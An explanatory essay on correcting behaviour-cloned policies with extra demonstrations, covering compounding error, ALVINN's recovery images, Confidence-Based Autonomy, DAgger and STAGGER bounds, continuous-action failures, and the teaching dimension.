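# Correcting imitation-learned policies after deployment through additional demonstrations

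## What a cloned policy is and how new demonstrations change it

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from records of an expert doing it. Engineers use it when the right behaviour is easier to show than to write down as rules, as with driving a car or tying a knot. The system can handle ordinary cases well but still fail badly in situations the records did not cover. Engineers usually fix this by recording more examples from the expert in the situations where the system failed.

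Suppose a car has to stay in its lane. Its *state* at each moment could be its position across the lane and its heading, or just the picture from its camera. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Here the possible actions might be to steer left, go straight or steer right. A *demonstration* is a record of states and the actions an expert took in them, so a minute of a person's driving, sampled ten times a second, yields 600 state-action pairs. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and its *horizon*, written T or H, is the number of steps in it.

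*Behaviour cloning* treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem. The state is the input, the expert's action is the correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ until its predictions match the answers. For policies that output probabilities, the standard measure of mismatch is the log loss. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write it with a history of observations and a task description as the input. With a plain state s instead, it reads

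$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s, and E is the average over D. If the driver steered left and the policy gave "left" a probability of 0.9, that pair contributes about 0.11 to the average. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so pairs where the policy confidently disagrees with the expert add the most. The policy this training produces is a *cloned policy*.

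### Why a low loss does not make a good driver

The average in that formula covers only the states the expert visited. Two policies can therefore agree on every frame of a careful driver's record and have the same loss, but steer in opposite directions once the car is half a metre off centre.

This would matter less for a program that labels photographs, because its answer for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But a car's steering affects what its camera shows a second later. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists this interaction between a learner's decisions and its own inputs as one difference between imitation learning and standard supervised learning. It relates the interaction to covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it meets in use.

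Some invented numbers make the mechanism plainer. Say the policy picks the wrong action in one of every hundred states in the expert's data, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the car somehow stayed on the expert's states throughout, that would mean about ten slips per episode, probably harmless ones. But the first slip leaves the car slightly to the right of where the expert would have been. The data hold fewer examples there, so the next slip is more likely, and it may carry the car further out. This is *compounding error*. The one-in-a-hundred figure describes the expert's states and is a poor guide to the *on-policy states*, the ones the policy itself reaches when it runs. (How fast the damage can grow with the horizon is a question for proofs.)

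Robomimic, a study cited by Gao and colleagues, compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real robot manipulation tasks. A low loss on held-out data did not guarantee success at the task.

### ALVINN

The best-known early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Its network was tiny by present standards, with a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input, five hidden units, and 30 output units that ranged from sharp left to sharp right. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, first trained it on 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate. He then switched to real driving. A person drove the van for about five minutes at roughly 4 miles per hour, and the network learned to predict the person's steering from the current image.

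Pomerleau identified the weakness of this scheme in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The person kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training data contained no examples of getting back to the middle, which the network would need to do once it drove by itself. Better drivers make this problem worse because they drift from the middle less often.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejected the obvious fix of having the driver swerve on purpose and recording the recoveries. Somebody would have had to switch learning off whenever the van swerved out and on again as it came back, or the network would have learned to leave the road as well as to return to it. The driver would also have had to swerve under many different conditions, which takes a long time and is dangerous in traffic.

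Pomerleau instead shifted and rotated each camera image in software, producing 14 more images in which the van appeared to sit off centre or at an angle. To label each new image with a correct steering direction, he used a simple geometric model to compute the arc that would bring the displaced van to the point ahead that the driver was steering towards. He could compute ALVINN's recoveries, rather than have a driver demonstrate them, because the correct steering for a displaced van on a flat road follows from geometry. I don't expect such a formula to exist for most tasks that people want to clone, so someone has to show the recovery.

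A second technique, a buffer of 200 past images, addressed forgetting. When training ended with a long straight stretch, a network that learned only from the latest images lost what it had learned about curves and steered straight ahead.

Pomerleau tested both techniques on a paved bike path. Three networks trained on a stretch that ended in a long right turn, and each then drove a different 100-metre stretch. The network trained only on the raw images soon ran off the right side. The network that also had the shifted images stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. Adding the buffer reduced those figures to 2.7 cm and 14.8 cm. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to the final right turn in training, so the test is better evidence for varied training data in general than for recoveries.

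### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

A car that swerves may be doing so for quite different reasons, and ALVINN ran into three of them.

A cloned policy can fail because states are missing from its training data. ALVINN's data lacked traffic as well as recoveries. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, notes that a four-minute training run contains few or no passing cars, and that the van could drive erratically when one appeared later. Extra demonstrations suit this cause best because they supply the missing data, provided that somebody records them in those states.

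The data can also contain bad actions. When a driver's attention lapses, the record may pair a road image with the wrong steering direction. Extra demonstrations can only dilute such records, so deleting or relabelling them is a more direct fix. Pomerleau found that the problem got worse when he discarded the images with the lowest error from his training buffer to give the network more practice on the hard ones. The mistaken records had high error, so they stayed in the buffer until the network learned the mistakes. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which ten of every 15 discarded images were those with the lowest error and the other five were chosen at random, which eventually removed the mistaken records.

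A policy can also learn a wrong cue from correct demonstrations. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. When he analysed the hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road and a heavy reliance on the ditch. More driving in the original direction would have strengthened this reliance, so extra demonstrations help with this problem only when they include situations where the cue doesn't predict the right action.

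Manufactured corrections can contain artefacts that no expert would have put there, and the shifted images contained one that misled the network. Shifting an image leaves a blank strip at its edge, which Pomerleau first filled by smearing nearby pixels sideways. The length of the smear tracked the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smears, which real roads do not have. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

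The boundary between the first and third causes is not sharp. The ditch on the left was also a state missing from the data. The distinction still matters to whoever plans the next recording session, because a wrong cue can cause trouble in places that look well covered, and someone who does not suspect the ditch has no reason to turn the van round. (Researchers have since reproduced wrong cues on purpose in simulation.)

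### The correction cycle

A *corrective demonstration* is an expert demonstration that someone adds after training, in a state where the learned policy acts badly or is about to. Producing useful ones takes more than the demonstration itself:

1. Notice the fault. A person watching may see it, an operator may have had to take over, or the policy's own confidence may drop.
2. Choose the states. The harm usually shows up later than the mistake. If a car clips a bumper, the state that needs a new label is probably the one where it began to change lanes.
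3. Demonstrate the right action from those states, and record who was in control. Gao and colleagues want logs to keep the action the policy proposed apart from the action the robot executed. They also separate an operator who pulls the robot back to protect something from one who shows how to finish the task, since the two teach different things.
4. Retrain, normally on the old and new data together. ALVINN's trouble with curves after a straight road is what can happen when recent examples crowd out earlier ones.
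5. Check the fault and the old skills by running the new policy. A low loss on the corrections is not enough, for the same reason that a low loss on the original data was not.

The retrained policy reaches new states and may make new mistakes there, so the cycle starts again. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the best-known algorithm of this kind, repeats the cycle systematically by having the expert label the states that each successive policy reaches.

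### Confidence-Based Autonomy

The term "corrective demonstration" comes from Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), where it refers to one half of an algorithm. It has since been used more loosely. Gao and colleagues apply it to demonstrations that cover failure states missing from successful runs, whatever the algorithm.

The other half, Confident Execution, determines when the agent should ask for help. Before each action, the agent runs two checks. The first detects unfamiliar states and fails if the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated state exceeds three times the average spacing in the data. The second detects ambiguous states, where similar situations have led to different actions. It fails if the policy's confidence in its chosen action is below a threshold, which the algorithm sets to the average confidence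 of the policy's past misclassifications on held-out data. If either check fails, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration.

Neither check catches a policy that chooses the wrong action with high confidence in a familiar state, so the teacher also watches the agent act. When it makes a mistake, she supplies the action it should have taken, and the algorithm attaches that action to the stored state in which the agent made its choice. For example, if the car has come too close behind another, she can indicate that it should have been moving into the passing lane.

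Chernova and Veloso tried this in a simulated highway game. The agent drove at a fixed 60 miles per hour among slower cars on a road with three lanes and two shoulders, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Every method started from the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving. Each demonstration is a single state-action pair, so the counts below are not comparable with those in studies that count whole episodes.

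| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in collision, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Agent's requests plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

As a baseline, a car that never changed lanes spent 30% of its time in collision. The teacher who had to guess in advance what the policy needed did poorly, and her progress was uneven. After 500 demonstrations, the car mostly drove on the empty left shoulder and rarely collided with anything. After another hundred, its driving was closer to the teacher's style and it preferred the centre lane, but it had not learned to avoid the cars there, and its collision rate rose to 38.8%.

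Learning from corrections alone took about 150 fewer demonstrations than the combined method, where many of the agent's requests concerned states in which it would have acted correctly anyway. But the agent that learned only from corrections had to make mistakes before it could be corrected, and it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. In the combined method, the agent's requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, mostly early in training. The teacher's corrections made up 73% of the last hundred demonstrations, when the agent rarely asked for help and a few collisions still occurred.

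There are reasons to treat the two zeros with some caution. Training with corrections continued until the teacher had nothing left to correct, and training with the combined method continued until the car drove without collisions. A clean result was therefore partly a condition for stopping, although the final test used a separate stretch of road. For the corrections-only run, Chernova and Veloso also slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher had time to react. The only teacher was one of the two authors.

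## Proofs about compounding error and about correcting it

Chernova and Veloso's highway results come from one game and one teacher, whereas a theorem covers every task that meets its assumptions. But most theorems about imitation bound the error on the worst such task, so a particular robot may do much better than the bound.

### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. To state the result, let each step of an episode cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the average total cost of a policy π over T steps. Write π* for the expert. Suppose that, averaged over the episode, the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Then

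$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

If the expert and the policy drive identical cars from the same starting point, with the same random events along the way, both cars are in the same state until the policy first disagrees with the expert. So the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t, the policy's error rate on the states the expert reaches at step t. After that the policy may be somewhere its training data never covered, so the proof assumes full cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. The error rates ε_t sum to εT over the T steps at which a first mistake could happen, and multiplying by the maximum cost of T after that mistake gives εT².

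For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 steps, which is the whole episode, so it is uninformative. We can calculate the loss exactly if we assume that the policy has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and that a mistake ruins that step and every later one. Step t is lost if any of the first t steps contained a mistake, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. Summed over the episode, the expected loss is about 37 steps out of 100. If each mistake ruins only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 1 step.

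With T = 10 the same two calculations give 0.53 and 0.1. So making the episode ten times longer multiplies the loss by about 70 when mistakes are permanent, and by 10 when they are not. (The quadratic growth has to stop eventually, since an episode can't lose more than T steps.)

Some problems attain the quadratic rate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program errs at rate ε in training, where it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. Their formula for this case gives about 29 wrong items out of 100 when ε is 0.01.

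*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this kind of argument as a reduction of imitation to supervised learning. The argument applies to any learning algorithm that achieves a low error rate on the expert's states. This generality makes the guarantee weak, because it must hold for every policy with error rate ε, including one that drives off the road after its first mistake.

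### Recoverability and DAgger

Whether the loss is 37 or 1 depends on how much a mistake adds to the total cost. Ross and colleagues measure this by supposing that the policy chooses one action in any state it might reach, and the expert then takes control for the rest of the episode. The number u is the most that this one action can add to the total cost, compared with having the expert act at that step too. A bound on u is called a *recoverability* condition. A bad twitch of the wheel on a wide, empty road may take three steps to correct, but beside a cliff u can be as large as the number of steps left.

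Suppose now that a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of *its own* states, the on-policy ones. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To see why, we can compare a series of drives. In drive k, the policy steers for the first k steps and the expert steers for the rest, so drive 0 is all expert and drive T is all policy. Drives k − 1 and k differ only in who acts at step k, after the policy has steered up to that point and before the expert steers the remaining steps. The cost rises by at most u if the policy and the expert disagree in the state the policy has reached, and otherwise stays the same. The policy disagrees εT times on average, so the total increase is at most uTε.

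For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives a bound of 3 extra steps when u = 3 and 100 when u = 100, which is no better than the bound for cloning.

The ε in this bound is the on-policy error rate, not the rate on the expert's states. DAgger is a procedure for making it small:

1. Start with an empty dataset and an initial policy.
2. Run the current policy for one or more episodes. Optionally, let the expert choose the action at a random fraction β of the steps, so that an early, clumsy policy doesn't spend all its time in states that will never matter again.
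3. Have the expert label every state the run visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and go back to step 2.
6. After K rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round an ordinary set of demonstrations. Setting it to 0 in every later round often worked best in practice. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to shrink towards zero.

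The guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the K policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_K + O(1)$$

Here ε_K is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the learner's class can achieve on the expert's labels for the states from all K rounds. The loss must be at least as large as the error rate. The O(1) term doesn't grow with T.

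The proof uses a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly and see the loss after each choice. DAgger always picks the policy that would have done best on all the data so far. When losses are bounded and strongly convex, the average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the current policy's error on the states it has just visited. The average on-policy error across rounds therefore comes close to ε_K, and at least one policy must have an error at or below that average. The recoverability theorem then implies that this policy also has a low cost.

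This guarantee applies to *some* policy in the sequence, which need not be the latest, and that matters when retraining a deployed policy. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or about 90,000 for u = 3 and T = 100, ignoring constants. That is too many for a human teacher, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why DAgger can work than as a schedule for using it.

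### When plain cloning does as well

The natural conclusion from these bounds is that cloning pays for T² and correction pays for T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is misleading. They count reward instead of cost and write H for the horizon. Two more quantities matter:

- R is the most reward an episode can bring, so the total always lies between 0 and R. A car that earns up to one point per step has R = H. A robot that earns a single point for a tied knot has R = 1, however long the tying takes.
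- B is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Neural networks have too many settings to count usefully, but a finite B keeps the formula simple.

The *regret* of a policy is the expert's average total reward minus the policy's. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Suppose also that one of the B policies copies it perfectly, an assumption called *realizability*. Then cloning with the log loss on N expert trajectories has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret of at most

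$$\frac{8R\,\log(2B/\delta)}{N}$$

or, without the constants, of order R log B / N. The horizon enters only through R. For a million policies, R = 100, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, the bound is about 14 points out of 100.

A simple version of the proof works when all B policies are deterministic. Let ρ be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The policy gets the same reward as the expert in episodes without a disagreement and at most R less in the others, so its regret is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement.

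The log loss is infinite for a policy that gives an expert's action zero probability, so training keeps only the policies that agree with all N demonstrations. A policy with disagreement probability ρ agrees with all of them with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). With B policies, the probability that training keeps any policy with ρ above log(B/δ)/N is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining policies have regret at most R log(B/δ)/N. Foster and colleagues compare the probability distributions of whole trajectories instead, so their proof also covers classes that contain randomised policies.

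This is consistent with the εT² bound, which takes an error rate as given and covers any policy that has it. The newer result concerns which policies training can select. The car in the earlier example slips in 1% of the expert's states. If the slips are independent over 100 steps, about 63% of episodes contain at least one, and the chance that the policy matches the expert throughout ten demonstrated episodes is below 1 in 20,000. So if the policy class contains a perfect copy of the expert, a few dozen demonstrations are enough to rule out this particular policy.

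Earlier analyses bounded the error per step by log B / N and then multiplied by RH. The factor of H accounts for the H steps at which the policy can err, even though each demonstration already tests the policy at all of them.

If a cloned policy still disagrees with its expert in 1% of held-out states after thousands of demonstrations, one of the theorem's assumptions has probably failed. Perhaps no policy in the class can copy the expert, or the training algorithm didn't find one that can, or the expert doesn't always act the same way in the same state.

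Can corrections improve on R log B / N? In general they can't, if cost is the number of trajectories. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times H/N. This holds even for algorithms that can question the expert during their own runs, and even though a single mistake in this problem costs at most one point. (They write μ for the recoverability bound, the counterpart of u when counting reward, so μ = 1 here.)

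One exception is policies with separate parameters for every time step. For these policies, log B grows in proportion to H, so cloning's regret is again quadratic in H for a task with up to one point per step. A version of DAgger improves on this regret by replacing R with μ. Most learned policies use the same parameters at every step, so this exception rarely applies.

Another exception seems closer to why engineers collect corrections. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's behaviour at step one is random and very complicated, while the right response at step two is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated behaviour, but DAgger can get step one wrong and learn to correct for it at step two, which takes only a few episodes.

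They also added to their two-policy problem a state that reveals which of the two policies is the expert's. The expert never goes there, so no recording contains it, and DAgger has no reason to go there either. An algorithm that deliberately visits it needs only a few episodes. (Teachers who can choose states freely have a similar advantage.)

Human experts don't act identically every time, and with such a stochastic expert, regret falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. When every step can earn a point, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with H², and interaction with the expert doesn't prevent this in the worst case. If no single deviation changes the expected reward by much in either direction, the number only needs to grow in proportion to H.

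### Counting labels instead of trajectories

A 1,000-step demonstration, a run in which an expert labelled 1,000 states, and a run in which the expert labelled only one state each count as one trajectory. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) still assumed that the expert is deterministic and that the policy class contains a perfect copy of it, but they counted labelled states instead of trajectories. They defined C as the effort of giving one label on request, relative to providing one state-action pair in an ordinary demonstration. They expect C to be at least 1, since the expert has to judge a situation that someone else got into.

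Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label at a time. It runs the current policy, picks one state at random from that run, asks the expert what to do there, updates the policy and starts again. At the end it keeps all the policies it went through and picks one at random for each episode. With N now standing for the number of labelled states, its regret is at most of order

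$$\frac{\mu H \log B}{N}$$

For the price of those N labels, an engineer could buy CN ordinary state-action pairs, which make CN/H full demonstrations. Putting that number into the cloning bound gives

$$\frac{R H \log B}{C N}$$

The two expressions differ only in that one has μ where the other has R/C. So STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. Being slightly below may not be enough, because the formulas leave out constants.

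The figures below use R = 100 and μ = 2, so R/μ = 50, with H = 100, log B = 10 and N = 10,000 labels. Regret is in points out of 100, with constants ignored.

| Cost ratio C | Demonstrations for the same price | Cloning bound | STAGGER bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The guarantee for corrections is five times better than the one for more demonstrations at C = 10, but only half as good at C = 100. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't show which method will perform better on a particular task.

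Li and Zhang's result is compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because STAGGER needs fewer labels but not fewer episodes. If R = H and μ = 1, cloning and STAGGER have the same bound after 1,000 episodes, but cloning uses 1,000 × H expert actions and STAGGER uses 1,000. STAGGER gets more from each label because it updates the policy after each one. If an expert labels a whole run at once, the policy can't change between labels. According to Li and Zhang, this delay multiplies the number of labelled states needed by H.

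They also assume that running the policy is free, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a road, each of STAGGER's 10,000 labels would come from a separate drive by a policy that still makes mistakes, so the drives could easily cost more than the labels.

Li and Zhang's cost model fits some kinds of correction better than others. A person who takes the wheel for ten seconds produces a run of consecutive labels, which may cost less than the same number of labels requested one at a time. They mention this case but leave it for later work.

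### Starting from an existing set of demonstrations

STAGGER starts from nothing, whereas a deployed policy comes with the demonstrations that trained it. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, starts from such a set. It discards every policy that disagrees with any demonstration, which leaves what learning theorists call the *version space*: the hypotheses that agree with all the data so far. It then runs STAGGER among the policies that remain. With N_off demonstrations and N_int labels on request, its regret is at most of order

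$$\min\left(\frac{R\,\log \tilde B}{N_{\text{off}}},\ \frac{\mu H \log B_{\text{bc}}}{N_{\text{int}}}\right)$$

B_bc is the number of policies left after discarding, so it is never larger than B and may be far smaller. B̃ is the number of policies that can be built by choosing a member of the class separately at each time step. Its logarithm can be up to H times that of B, which makes the left-hand term weaker than the ordinary cloning bound. Li and Zhang suspect the flaw is in their proof, not the algorithm.

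The formula only ensures that the mixture does not do much worse than either source alone. To show that it can do much better, Li and Zhang constructed an example about driving along a cliff:

- On the cliff edge, the right action nearly always keeps the car on the edge, and occasionally moves it to a safe slope. Any wrong action sends it over the cliff for the rest of the episode.
- On the slope, the right action takes the car back to the edge. A wrong action takes it to a rest area.
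- In the rest area, a car that doesn't know the right action stays there until the episode ends. The expert never makes a mistake on the slope, so no demonstration includes the rest area.

There are more than 10H actions to choose from, so guessing rarely works. Cloning has no data about the rest area, so it has to stay out by learning the right action almost everywhere on the slope, which the expert seldom visits. STAGGER alone has trouble much earlier, because its first policies keep falling off the cliff and it sees new parts of the edge very slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations. When its policy later errs on the slope and ends up in the rest area, a label there shows it the way out, so it doesn't need to learn the slope.

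Let each demonstration cost H and each label cost C. In a world with S states, the mixture matches the expert's reward with roughly S/H demonstrations and a constant number of labels, at a total cost of order S + C. Cloning can still be far from the expert after on the order of S demonstrations, which cost HS, and STAGGER can still be far from the expert after HS labels, which cost HSC. For S = 1,000, H = 100 and C = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are about 1,000 for the mixture, 100,000 for cloning and 1,000,000 for STAGGER.

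Li and Zhang designed the example to produce this gap, so its size does not predict how large the gap would be in practice. But the example resembles a common situation after deployment, in which a policy handles the usual states well and fails in states its expert had no reason to visit. The resemblance is weaker where the old data contain mistakes. WARM-STAGGER permanently discards any policy that disagrees with even one record, so a single lapse of attention by the driver, like those Pomerleau found in ALVINN's data, would eliminate the correct policy.

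### When actions are continuous

So far, an action has counted as a mistake whenever it differs from the expert's. That makes sense for an action like "move one lane left", but not for a steering angle. If the expert steers 3.20 degrees and the policy steers 3.21, the policy has made a mistake. Nearly every action is a mistake by this definition, so ε is close to 1 and the εT² bound exceeds the cost of any possible episode.

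How much error accumulates depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a driving policy adds a new error of 1 millimetre at every step. If each step also shrinks the existing deviation by a tenth, the total levels off at 10 millimetres, but if each step enlarges it by a tenth, the car is about 138 metres off after 100 steps.

One might hope that systems of the shrinking kind are safe to clone. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they need not be. The conditions are mild:

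- States and actions are continuous, and the system responds to actions smoothly and deterministically, in a way the learner does not know in advance.
- The system is exponentially stable, which means that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. This holds both under the expert's control and without any feedback at all.
- The expert is deterministic and smooth, so similar states lead to similar actions.
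- The learner sees only the expert's own trajectories and can't interact with the expert or the system afterwards.
- The learned policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that is the same in every state.

In some problems that meet all of these conditions, the policy's error when it runs is exponentially larger in H than the lowest error a learner could achieve on the expert's states, whichever training algorithm is used.

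The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would imitate the experts poorly, and any policy that imitates them well destabilises one of the two systems. In the millimetre example, the system left alone shrinks deviations, but the learned policy reacts to them in the wrong way and makes them grow.

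The result is harsher for systems that are unstable without control. On some of these problems, every method that learns only from the expert's trajectories fails, whatever kind of policy it produces. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the blow-up if the expert is smooth, keeps the system stable, and produces trajectories that are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. This result gives a mathematical form to Pomerleau's complaint about careful drivers, whose data have very little spread.

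Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common robotics practices fix these failures in different circumstances.

*Action chunking* means that the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. It works for systems that are stable without feedback, because the policy can't react wrongly to a deviation during a chunk and the system has time to damp it. If the chunks are long enough, the total error over an episode of any length is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

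Chunking avoids the lower bound only if the policy executes the whole chunk. If it predicts eight actions but takes a new observation and replans after one, the bound still applies. A robot arm that receives target positions and uses a fast low-level controller to reach them is often stable in the required sense. Chunking does not protect a system that falls over without correction.

*Noise injection* can help with those systems. In half of the demonstrations, it adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands before they take effect, but the recording keeps only the commands the expert intended. If the expert can keep the system stable, and the system and the policies are smooth enough, the error over an episode is at most proportional to T times the error on this mixed dataset, instead of exponential in T.

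The disturbances push the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the expert demonstrates most recoveries in those directions. The undisturbed half of the runs is necessary because disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on them can have a small permanent error.

This also removes one of Pomerleau's objections to deliberate swerving, because the recording contains no swerve to learn. The danger in traffic remains.

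Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, avoiding exponential error does not require repeated rounds of correction. It can be enough for an expert to record disturbed demonstrations once, before anyone has trained a policy. They leave open how much further rounds would add. Corrections can still help a policy that is already running, because the lower bound concerns learners that see only the expert's normal trajectories. Corrective demonstrations begin in other states, so they can supply the missing information too.

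### What the proofs assume

The assumption most likely to fail is that some policy in the class copies the expert perfectly. ALVINN, for example, had only a 960-pixel image to drive from, while a human driver can also check mirrors and hear horns. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that can't reproduce the expert everywhere because their sensors or bodies differ from the expert's. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and they argue that it therefore needs to interact with its environment.

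If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε₀ of the expert's states, the bound again depends on the horizon H. Foster and colleagues show that for cloning with a simple count of errors, the bound then has an extra term of order RHε₀, which is unavoidable in the worst case. With R = H = 100 and ε₀ = 0.001, this term is about 10 points out of 100, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The theorem that casts most doubt on corrections therefore doesn't cover this case, where corrections seem most useful.

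The size of the policy class is another difficulty. A network with a million 32-bit weights has about 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so log B is about 22 million, and the bound R log B / N would be uninformative until N reached 22 million demonstrations. Some measures of size are sharper. For policies that are linear in a set of features, Foster and colleagues replace log B with roughly the number of features. But putting a large network's parameter count into one of these formulas won't give a useful estimate of how many corrections are needed, and the bounds are better used to show what that number depends on.

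Recoverability is also hard to use quantitatively. Both u and μ are maxima over states and actions, so a single state where one wrong action is disastrous makes them large, even if the policy almost never goes near it. An engineer with a deployed robot usually doesn't know μ or C, so can't tell whether the cost ratio is above or below R/μ.

The proofs about DAgger and STAGGER also assume that the expert gives the right label in any state. People may not, because they normally steer by watching the effect of their last movement, and they can't do that when labeling somebody else's drive. The bounds compare policies on the task that produced the data, so they don't cover a road that has changed since then.

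DAgger labels every state in a run, and STAGGER labels one chosen at random, but a person correcting a deployed robot steps in when she notices something wrong. Her labels therefore cluster around visible failures, and the averages in these proofs no longer describe her data. Each label may be more useful, since she doesn't spend effort on states the policy already handles. But her labels may also leave out a less noticeable mistake a few seconds earlier that caused the failure.

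## Proofs about the fewest demonstrations that teach a policy

In the theorems about cloning, the states come from the expert's runs, and in those about DAgger and STAGGER, they come from the learner's. A teacher who understands the task could instead choose each state, and might then need far fewer demonstrations. *Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose these states. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes it as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher starts with a policy and looks for the smallest dataset from which the learning algorithm will produce it.

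A teacher who already knows how to do a task still has to look for training data if she can't give the learner her skill directly. A good driver, for example, can't write her skill down as a million network weights, so she has to teach it through examples.

### Random and chosen examples

Suppose a car's policy only has to decide when to steer back towards the centre of the lane. The state is the car's distance right of centre, from 0 to 1 metre, and the correct rule is to steer left once the distance passes a threshold θ. The learner can choose any rule of this form, so it only has to find θ.

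If n examples come from random distances, they lie about 1/n metres apart. The threshold could be anywhere between the last "go straight" and the first "steer left", so locating it to within a millimetre takes about 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses its own questions needs to ask about ten questions, because it can halve the remaining interval each time by asking about the middle. A teacher who knows θ needs two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives these figures for a threshold between 0 and 1 and points out that the teacher still needs only two examples for greater precision.

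Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. A *teaching set* for a target is a set of labelled examples that agrees with the target and with no other hypothesis in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a target c is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class C is that of its hardest member:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

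where 𝒯(c) contains all the teaching sets for c. Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work for every learner that agrees with its data. Otherwise the teacher and the learner could agree on a code in which the choice of the first example gives away the target, whatever its label.

The smallest number of demonstrations that can teach a policy depends on the learner as well as the task. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, consider a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples (the version space). If it is learning a whole-number threshold from examples among the integers 1 to 10, two examples are enough, or one if the threshold is at either end. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples identifies it exactly, because other thresholds always fit the same examples. But a support vector machine (SVM), which puts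 its boundary midway between the nearest examples of each kind, learns the exact threshold from two examples placed symmetrically around it.

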